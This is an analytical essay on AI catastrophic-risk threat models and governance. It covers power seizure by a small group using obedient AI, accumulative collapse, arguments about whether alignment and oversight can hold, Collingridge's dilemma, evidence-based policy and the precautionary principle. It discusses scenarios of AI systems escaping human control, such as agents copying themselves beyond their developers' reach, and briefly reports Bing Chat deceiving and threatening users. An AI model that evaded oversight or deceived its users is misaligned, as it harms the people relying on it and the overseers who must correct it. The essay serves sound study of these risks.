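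The group might be a government or the leaders of an AI company. It would first replace the people most able to obstruct it, perhaps claiming that this would save money. It would then use AI to watch everyone else. Bales notes that facial recognition already makes video surveillance useful on a scale that was once impossible, and that states can use AI to identify protesters. Kasirzadeh describes how this could escalate, as citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Once opposition was weak enough, the group could ignore a court ruling or cancel an election, and nobody whose cooperation it needed could object.

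This threat model requires AI systems that obey the group, whereas the paperclip story requires a system that doesn't do what its makers intended. A perfectly obedient AI system would therefore remove the danger in the paperclip story but increase this one. The group also needs systems that can do both office work and physical work, such as policing a street, and it has to get so far ahead that its rivals cannot restrain it.

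Bales assumes that this last condition will not hold in the coming decades. He observes that even the United States after the Cold War faced other countries and corporations strong enough to limit what it did, and that no single actor has ever been able to defy the whole world. This is a strong reason to doubt that a permanent world dictatorship will arise, but it is less reassuring about a single country, where a ruling group needs to overpower only its own citizens and deter outsiders from interfering.

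People would have to intervene before the group automated the jobs of those who could refuse to cooperate. Developers could train systems to refuse plainly illegal orders, and legislatures could require several independent people to authorise any use of AI in policing or war. A ban on advanced AI would not necessarily help, since Cappelen and colleagues mention that leaders might impose one to entrench their own authority if they saw new AI as a threat to the arrangements that favour them.

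### One catastrophe or many smaller harms?

Kasirzadeh calls the takeover by a paperclip maker a decisive risk, meaning an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it needs no final shock. A small group could seize power in a week or over twenty years.

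To illustrate accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos are so common that people no longer agree on basic facts, and governments of every kind watch their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot. Because nobody trusts official information, attempts to restore order fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Societies might well have survived any one of these problems alone.

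Such a story differs from a long list of troubles only if the harms make one another worse. According to Bales, the damage from all the harms together must be much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. The WannaCry cyberattack, for instance, cost Britain's health service £92 million. If a similar attack struck during an epidemic, while fake messages told patients that open hospitals had closed, more people would die than if the three events had happened in different years.

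Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the same might not be true today because the modern world is far more tightly connected. She cites the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic is good evidence that problems now spread quickly, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. She acknowledges that researchers still need simulations to test the idea and ways to recognise when harms are nearing a dangerous level.

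The two kinds of risk call for different kinds of oversight. Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI to guard against a decisive catastrophe, similar to the international rules on nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she proposes many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

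### The two-premise argument

Cappelen and two other philosophers reduce the case for existential risk from AI to two premises. The first is that AI systems will become powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. The second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects people to survive for the next few thousand years has to think one of these premises is false, and the philosophers find four main ways one could be.

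| How people survive | Premise that fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science proves too hard | AI becomes extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and AI can help to improve AI |
| Cultural plateau: people ban the research | AI becomes extremely powerful | Each country or company gains by continuing while others stop |
| Alignment: the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy people | Powerful AI destroys humanity | People and AI systems would compete for resources and control |
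| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | Powerful AI destroys humanity | It has to work almost perfectly for a very long time |

Oversight is difficult partly because small yearly risks add up. Suppose oversight had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing fatally each year (an invented figure), regardless of what happened in other years. The chance of at least one fatal failure in *n* years would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% over 1,000 years. Safety methods might improve over such a long time, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that new abilities would sometimes develop faster than the methods for controlling them, and that one such period could be enough for a fatal failure.

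Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail, so the chance of destruction is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that each later one fails given that those before it have failed. If each way has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. A ninefold difference in the guesses therefore changes the result by a factor of 6,561.

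Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They argue that to get below that, someone who puts the chance of extremely powerful AI at 20% must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on guessed probabilities and on the list of ways to survive being complete. Adding a fifth way, also with a 50% chance, would cut a 6.25% risk to about 3%. One candidate, which Cappelen and colleagues discuss only briefly, is that several misaligned systems keep one another in check.

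They acknowledge that starting from survival puts the burden of proof on sceptics. A sceptic can fairly reply that the second premise needs its own support, because an AI system powerful enough to destroy humanity will not necessarily do so. That support has to come from the argument that power is useful for most goals, so doubts about how open-ended an AI system's goals will be also apply to the argument from survival.

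Preventing an AI accident could make a later, worse disaster more likely, which is uncomfortable for people who work on safety. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because no disaster occurs, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they think safety researchers should plan how to turn an accident or a near miss into support for a ban.

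### Is the subject too speculative?

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review mainly from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examined how academic papers make such futures seem plausible. In September 2024 the researchers searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science. From 188 different publications, they kept 81 peer-reviewed papers that dealt mainly with existential risk from AI.

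Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI as a rival to human beings and judge its progress by contests such as chess. A considerable share link the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and some treat these as inevitable. Almost none discuss the chips, data centres, investment or politics on which AI depends. Bareis and colleagues conclude that such futures are mostly "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. They want more attention to who owns the infrastructure and how much power the big technology companies hold.

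The review uses phrases like "almost no contribution" where counts would have been more useful, so it is hard to tell how dominant each tendency is. It also leaves out books, reports and preprints, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared four months after their search and is about wages, taxes and corporate influence, which are close to the subjects they found missing.

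None of the three threat models requires a conscious machine. An agent that seeks resources needs only the ability to plan and act, and the philosopher Leonard Dung, whose paper is in the review, defines dangerous AI by abilities such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues also worry that a focus on distant dangers takes attention from present ones. If Kasirzadeh is right, much of the work on the two overlaps, because reducing surveillance or disinformation today also makes a later collapse less likely.

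Their complaint about infrastructure is harder to dismiss. The paperclip story doesn't explain how the system would get its computers, or why nobody would notice how much electricity it used. David Thorstad, one of the few exceptions in the review, argues that growth in AI will be limited by resource shortages and the laws of physics. Accounting for infrastructure improves the threat models, because anything an AI system depends on gives people a place to intervene. The point about corporate power is just as useful, since an AI company is one of the groups that might escape the checks on its power.

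### What would count as "too far"?

One proposal is to limit what AI systems can do. Cappelen and colleagues consider a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, while current systems remain legal. They worry that the line between AGI and legal systems would be fuzzy. Bans with clearer lines would mean giving up far more. A ban on all machine learning would outlaw spam filters along with the dangerous systems, and a ban on artificial computation could mean outlawing programming languages.

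Limits on computer chips may be more practical, because large AI models need special chips that are scarce and very hard to make. Governments could monitor how buyers use these chips, or ban the production of any chip that could train a sufficiently powerful model. Research on less powerful systems could continue.

Another proposal is to keep particular decisions for people, commonly by requiring a person's approval whenever an AI system controls essential infrastructure or powerful weapons. Cappelen and colleagues object that the person may miss something, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise them closely. If a system has been right 500 times in a row and an officer has ten seconds to approve its next target, the officer will probably approve it. The rule will do little unless it also gives the officer enough time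 and information to refuse.

Bajgar and Horenovsky, whose paper is among the 81 in the Karlsruhe review, would define the limit by negative human rights, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. They apply these rights to any system that could violate them, including a self-driving car, which avoids arguments about how intelligent a system is. But this approach would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, since a firm violates none of these rights when it lets software choose its suppliers.

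A better test for that danger is whether people could still take the decision back. A hospital that lets an AI system schedule its operations has not gone too far if the staff could do the scheduling themselves next week. But it may have gone too far, without anyone deciding to, if nobody there remembers how.

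## Why study harms before there is proof of them?

If people can easily undo a harm, they lose little by waiting to see whether it happens. A hospital whose staff could take back the scheduling next week can try an AI system and drop it if patients miss their operations. The case for studying a harm in advance depends on waiting being more expensive than that. It has four premises:

1. AI could do serious harm of kinds that have not yet occurred.
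2. For some of these harms, proof will come only when the damage is very costly or impossible to undo.
3. Research can find out something useful about them before then.
4. People can act on what the research finds.

If all four are true, some of this research is worth doing now. The conclusion is modest because it supports only research, not a law or a ban, and doesn't specify how much. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely could still accept it. Most of the disagreement is about whether proof would come too late and whether anyone can learn much about a harm before it happens.

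### Why proof tends to come late

The best-known account of the problem is Collingridge's dilemma, from *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980). To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, it is easy to change, but people rarely know what it will do. By the time its effects are plain, businesses and habits depend on it, and "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as the writer Evgeny Morozov quotes Collingridge in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

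*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the internet's history as an example. Engineers designed the early network for a small community of users who trusted one another. By 1976, computer scientists were already warning that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Policymakers responded to the incident but didn't fix the underlying weaknesses. Once the internet became commercial, so many companies and users relied on the old design that its security gaps became very hard to fix.

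But the same early design made the internet's enormous benefits possible, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. A more guarded network might have attracted fewer users, so it is hard to know how much an earlier intervention would have helped.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that they could reverse or correct, so that mistakes would do little damage, rather than try to get better at prediction. This challenges research on future harms, since money spent on forecasting AI could instead go towards keeping it easy to change. But the two are hard to separate in practice. A hospital can't keep staff trained to do every job that software now does, so somebody has to think about which jobs staff would most need to take back.

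Some decisions also cannot be reversed, so knowledge about their harms is useful only if it comes beforehand. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download and run it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that users can more easily remove its safeguards. If the model turned out to be good at helping people make biological weapons, the developer could do very little. Loss of control would be the most extreme case, because people would lose the ability to correct mistakes, which Collingridge wanted to preserve.

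### When is it most useful to look ahead?

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) defends "anticipatory ethics", which means identifying the ethical problems of a new technology in advance and using that knowledge to shape it. He thinks it is most needed when progress is rapid, discoveries could reach the whole of society quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence which of them happens.

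AI clearly meets the condition about progress. In mid-2022, as Lazar recalls, people commonly described AI as superhuman in a few narrow areas and useless just outside them. A program could beat anyone at Go but would fail if the rules changed slightly. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The same systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

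The speed of adoption is more disputed. Lazar cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that new technology often takes a long time to move from the laboratory into products. If they are right about AI, people have more time to wait and see. Lazar replies that the companies behind frontier research also own or finance much of the software people already use, so they can deliver a new model to billions of people with an update. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but probably less than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

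Both sides are partly right, because people can get access to AI much faster than they can reorganise work around it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only access, so this harm could follow soon after a release. Gradual disempowerment requires firms and governments to depend on AI for most of their decisions, which takes far longer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more reassuring about gradual disempowerment than about misuse.

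The possible outcomes also vary widely. Lazar mentions economic growth ten times faster than today's, and a permanent advantage for attackers over defenders in computer security. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly stall by 2030, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Some of this variation reflects ignorance, since one group of experts may be wrong, but a government that cannot tell which group has to take both possibilities seriously.

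AI only partly meets the condition of influence. Lazar contrasts AI with cloning and medicine, where ethicists can advise on whether to go ahead but can do little to adjust the result. AI developers can deliberately shape how a model behaves. Few developers work at the frontier, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot yet reliably train models to behave as intended, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

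Lazar cites discrimination by machine learning as evidence that anticipating harms can help reduce them. Researchers showed that careless use of algorithms would produce predictable biases, proposed ways to reduce them, and argued against using systems that nobody could repair. He credits them with keeping the harm smaller than readers of their work might have feared. This is plausible, but the harm would also have been smaller than feared if the fears were exaggerated, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. The example is also only partly one of foresight, because much of the public recognition of this bias followed well-publicised failures, as the Cambridge researchers noted.

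### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of Collingridge's problem when deciding how early to make rules for AI. Bengio and colleagues call it the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may introduce useless or harmful rules. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was mainly concerned that a technology could become hard to change, but the evidence dilemma also includes the risk that bad rules will be hard to remove.

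Acting early can go wrong. Some governments, for example, decide which models to regulate by how much computation went into training them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, so a threshold that counts only training computation may miss some of the models it was supposed to cover.

Waiting for proof of harm is risky because problems may not show up before release. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. A company that relied on those scores would have learned about the problem from its users after release.

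A company can correct some of a model's mistakes with an update, but an update cannot undo an epidemic that someone used the model to help start. In 2025, several AI companies found that they could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, although nobody had proved that the models would help in this way. The safeguards were a precaution, and a fairly modest one compared with not releasing the models at all.

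The evidence is much stronger for some harms than for others. Evidence of harm from AI-generated media is robust, for example, while researchers studying possible future harms rely on modelling, laboratory experiments and theory. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They used evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement does not cover developments in 2026.

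Waiting does not by itself produce the missing evidence, because companies keep much of what they know about their training data and safety problems to themselves. The systems they use internally can also be more capable than those they sell. Independent researchers usually can't afford to train a comparable model to check the companies' claims. If nobody requires companies to share this information, a government could wait for years and still know much less than they do.

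### How much evidence should policymakers ask for?

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models. He said the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had opposed the bill partly because they saw little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

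*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, made a more careful argument that year. It argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, but it supported lighter steps such as monitoring and reporting incidents. It also called for research on marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older technology. For example, if a chatbot gives dangerous instructions that anyone could find with a search engine in ten minutes, banning it would be a major restriction that makes almost nobody safer.

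In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the existing evidence gives a distorted picture of the harms, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect some of them.

One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them, so other developers could not learn from its mistakes. Another reason is that some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily detect when a model insults an ethnic group. They have a harder time detecting when it describes the group in subtly worse terms, which models often still do after developers train them not to be openly offensive.

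Unprecedented harms are the hardest to find in past data. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth flight in 1986. Those successes had made engineers more willing to neglect safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues also worry about who produces the evidence. Many AI researchers work for, or have taken money from, companies that new rules would affect. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* omitted business affiliations for five of its 17 authors, and a later note said only that several had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a good reason to read the article critically, but they don't make its argument wrong, because it is reasonable to demand strong evidence before passing a costly law.

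Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful can be a reason to delay banning it, but not to delay the label, which helps people find out. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI rules to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. For example, governments could require developers to register their frontier models, report serious incidents and let independent experts assess the risks.

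Companies might object that these rules are a burden, or that they will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding measures on the list, and that if the information leads to stricter rules, it will be because lawmakers found it persuasive. Both replies are reasonable, but Casper and colleagues say little about the drawbacks of disclosure. A detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help its developer's competitors, or somebody who wants to attack the model.

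Evidence also doesn't prevent harm if people ignore it. Engineers had warnings before Challenger's last flight, but the launch went ahead. And some harms might give little warning, so a rule about reporting incidents would produce its first clear evidence of them only after the disaster.

### What California learned from older industries

After his veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a report on how California should govern AI, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should consider predicted harms as well as observed ones. They note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

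They support this with the histories of other industries. By the 1950s studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. The companies responded by paying for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. The first American warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". In 1998 the companies agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

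This is a strong argument for making companies disclose what they know, but a weaker one for studying harms in advance, because smoking was already killing people. Climate change is a closer match, because scientists foresaw the damage before most of it had happened. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil researchers later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. However, AI researchers can't rely on well-tested physics as climate scientists could.

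Bommasani and colleagues say that AI companies need not share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. Another weakness of the examples is that the early warnings about smoking and the climate turned out to be right, whereas a fair test of early warnings would also include false alarms.

Their pesticide example suggests a way to ease the evidence dilemma. American regulators can approve a pesticide conditionally and re-evaluate it as scientists learn more. This applies Collingridge's advice to the law itself. If lawmakers can easily correct a rule, they lose less by introducing it too early.

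By 2025 the two sides had moved quite close together. Bommasani and colleagues recommended greater transparency, outside assessments, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm, all similar to goals on the list of 15. Bommasani and Casper then joined the writing group for *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues had judged that the European Union fully met nine of their 15 goals, while Britain and the United States each met one. Bengio and colleagues report that governments in China, the European Union and the United States have since begun to introduce more measures of this kind, though it is too early to know how useful they will be. The remaining dispute is over whether to impose costly restrictions while the evidence is incomplete, which is the question the precautionary principle addresses.

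### When an "if" becomes a "now"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a more basic objection in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of writing on the ethics of nanotechnology. Writers would start with a remote technical possibility and work out what would follow if it came about. By the end, they were treating it as something that needed attention now, although nobody had shown that it would ever happen. Nordmann thought this wasted people's limited capacity for ethical concern.

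The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A writer might say that if an agent could copy itself across the internet, nobody could switch it off. A few pages later, the writer asks what we should do about agents that nobody can switch off, and no longer mentions that this depends on agents being able to copy themselves.

Lazar's approach is meant to keep claims about future harms conditional. He recommends staying within what he calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within that range, he recommends looking for particular hazards rather than predicting how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents will enter an economy in which a few large technology companies already have great power over their users. Lazar expects this to push towards more concentrated power, but he presents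 it as one tendency that people could resist.

He also thinks that transformative AI, which would rapidly change almost every part of society, is within the horizon, though he accepts that reasonable experts disagree. His reasons are that it will probably resemble present systems and that the world will look broadly familiar when it arrives. That may be true at first, but it is much less likely to be true five years later, because this kind of AI would by definition have changed the institutions the analysis relied on.

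Nordmann's objection also overlooks how long preparation can take. Suppose a reliable way to stop runaway agents would take six years to develop, and there is a 10% chance of needing it within six years (both figures are invented). The agents don't exist yet, but people have to decide now whether to start work, so moving from "if" to "now" is justified in this case. Nordmann can still fairly ask someone to defend the 10%, and that probability is often the weakest part of arguments about AI harms.

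### Does the research help to sell AI?

Another complaint is that warnings about AI work as advertising. To study what a very powerful system might do, researchers have to suppose that companies could soon build one, which is also what the companies want investors to believe. Lazar replies that a conditional claim cannot plausibly add to the hype, and that progress has been so fast that an accurate description may sound like exaggeration.

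The first part of this reply is too quick. A researcher may state a claim conditionally, but a journalist can easily drop the condition in a headline. Critics can also repeat a company's claims without checking them. Lazar himself mentions people who feared that targeted advertising would control our behaviour. He thinks they trusted the advertising companies' claims too much, when research had found modest effects at best.

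Researchers can reduce this problem by relying on independent tests instead of company announcements, and by saying plainly what present systems cannot do. But the complaint is about a warning's effects, and a warning that raises a company's share price could still be correct.

### Does it distract people from present harms?

Critics also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and fraud. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of this claim through three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. They read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society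 or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

People were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

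This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of how to communicate AI risk, also suggests that warnings of extinction influence the public less than critics fear. In message tests with 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Campaigners who want public support therefore have a reason to talk about present harms as well.

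However, a funder cannot spend the same money on two problems, even if a person can worry about both at once. The experiments measured what people felt after reading headlines, not how foundations divide their grants, which problems researchers choose or how lawmakers spend their time. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong that cites the study, claims more in its title than the experiments support.

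Competition for money and jobs is also closer to what Silva meant when arguing that AI safety had drawn attention away from racism. Lazar is right that only evidence can settle whether work on one problem takes away from work on another, and he adds that future harms might turn out to be morally more serious than present ones. A new university post in AI safety takes away from AI ethics if the money would otherwise have paid for an ethics post, but not if it comes from a donor who would never have funded one.

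## When does an uncertain harm justify precaution?

Research into a possible harm takes money and researchers' time. Delaying or banning an AI system can be a much greater loss, because people go without whatever good it would have done. Someone can therefore support the research and still oppose every restriction based on it. Governments have faced the same problem with chemicals, crops and pollution since at least the 1970s, and both sides of the argument about AI borrow heavily from that older debate.

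### A weak version and a strong version

Governments agreed on the best-known version of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is weak because it rules out only one reason for delay. A government can still decline to act because the threat is minor or the measure is too expensive.

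In January 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists agreed on a much stronger version at a meeting in Wisconsin. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The threat does not have to be serious or irreversible. The statement also shifts the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity.

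Suppose a company wants to release an AI model, and tests leave it unclear whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the Rio version, a government could not use the unclear results as an excuse to skip a cost-effective safeguard. Under the Wingspread version, the company could not release the model until it had shown the model was safe. It might never manage that, because even a large number of harmless answers would not prove that the model can't give a harmful one.

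### Precautions carry risks too

The best-known critic of the strong version is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) agrees that regulators should not need certainty of harm, and compares sensible precautions with smoke alarms and insurance. It objects that regulation can also damage health or the environment, and so can doing nothing. If people must avoid every step that might cause harm, they can neither allow an activity nor restrict it. The principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", Sunstein wrote in an article for the Cato Institute.

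Precaution about AI can itself cause harm. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics website, points out that AI has sped up vaccine development and the modelling of how proteins fold. Suppose a regulator holds back a system that designs proteins because somebody might use it to design a toxin. People who needed a vaccine could die because of the delay. Neither the company nor the regulator can prove that its preferred choice is safe.

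Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems useful only because people look at one risk at a time. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, while paying little attention to others, such as heat waves. This habit could make people worry too much about AI, since a runaway AI agent is much easier to picture than a patient who died because nobody had discovered the right drug. But it could also make them worry too little, since they use helpful chatbots every day and have never seen anyone lose control of a very powerful system.

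### Guarding against the worst case

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find a core of cases in which precaution clearly makes sense. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses an example to show why maximin fails as a general rule. One option could yield 7 or 6, and the other could yield 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first option, giving up a possible extra 8 to avoid losing 1.

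Gardiner therefore limited maximin to decisions that meet four conditions, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Buying home insurance is an everyday example. A family pays a small premium each year, which it hardly misses, so that a fire won't leave it homeless.

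Whether the conditions hold for AI depends on the precaution. A developer gives up very little by taking server passwords away from an AI agent. Gardiner's rule supports removing them if there is a credible account of how the agent could otherwise copy itself beyond the developer's reach. A worldwide ban on frontier AI is harder to justify by this rule. People who hope that AI will help to cure their illness care a great deal about the gains they would lose, so the second condition fails for them. A ban in one country might not guarantee an acceptable minimum either, because developers elsewhere could still build the dangerous system.

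In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel says Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. He points out that many other rules also recommend a precaution that prevents catastrophe at almost no cost, so their agreement gives little guidance when a precaution is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), another reply to Gardiner, goes further and argues that precaution is a collection of different practices, which nobody can rank from weak to strong.

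Two cautious rules can disagree. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that may be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink from it. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. If people add the chemical and the lake dies anyway, the total is −17, whereas doing nothing can never be worse than −12. Maximin selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, so it favors doing nothing. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Adding the chemical could fall short by at most 5, but doing nothing could fall short by 7, so this rule favors adding it. A call for caution is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the priority is to avoid the worst outcome or the largest shortfall.

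### Matching the precaution to the threat

Steel describes the main difficulty as a dilemma. Critics say that the weak version of the precautionary principle is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong version contradicts itself. He answers the second objection with a more exact account of proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match how plausible and how severe the threat is.

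He divides any use of the precautionary principle into three parts: a harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. Changing any part gives a different version of the principle. A proportionate precaution must pass two tests. The first is consistency: the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also be a reason to avoid it. The second is efficiency: if several precautions are consistent, people should prefer the least costly one.

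The rule "if an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, ban it" fails the consistency test when applied to frontier AI. A ban could possibly cause a catastrophe too, for example if governments continued the research in secret military programmes with less outside scrutiny, so the rule would also forbid the ban. A narrower rule might require extra safeguards when experiments suggest that a model could help someone kill thousands of people. This rule is consistent because nobody has comparable evidence that the safeguards would kill thousands. If a filter on dangerous questions works as well as withholding the whole model, and costs less, the filter is preferable because it is more efficient.

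This is a better answer to Sunstein than Gardiner's, because it also covers precautions that have downsides. But a lot depends on how much evidence people require, which Steel deliberately leaves adjustable. An AI company could insist on a standard of evidence that no warning would meet, while a campaigner could accept a story about a runaway agent as enough. To be consistent, though, each must apply the same standard to the harm and to the side effects of preventing it.

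The weak version is also less trivial than critics claim. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that governments should postpone any regulation aimed at existential risk from AI until regulators know more. He also thinks such regulation would cost too much, which is a valid reason under the Rio version. But under that version he could not reject a cheap safeguard against a serious threat only because scientists still disagreed.

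### Do governments have a duty to regulate AI?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether this threat exists, which makes it more uncertain than a known hazard whose probability is unclear, but they argue that the precautionary principle was made for such disagreement. In 1991, when the science of climate change was less settled, an ambassador from the Pacific island state of Vanuatu told negotiators that small islands could not wait for proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

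A government might have permission to take precautions without having a duty to. Courts have often treated the precautionary principle as a permission. For example, judges at the World Trade Organization have accepted that a government may base health rules on the views of a respected minority of scientists. Druzin and colleagues argue for a duty, relying partly on a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal said that governments sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. Druzin and colleagues also draw on the right to life, partly because human rights courts can hear complaints, whereas it might be hard to find another international court with the power to judge a dispute about AI.

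The legal reach of the precautionary principle is uncertain. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as part of general international law. The decisions that Druzin and colleagues cite mostly concern pollution, food, medicines and other products, and some legal scholars think that, outside particular treaties, the principle applies only to the environment. Extending it to a disputed risk from future AI systems would be a large step for any court.

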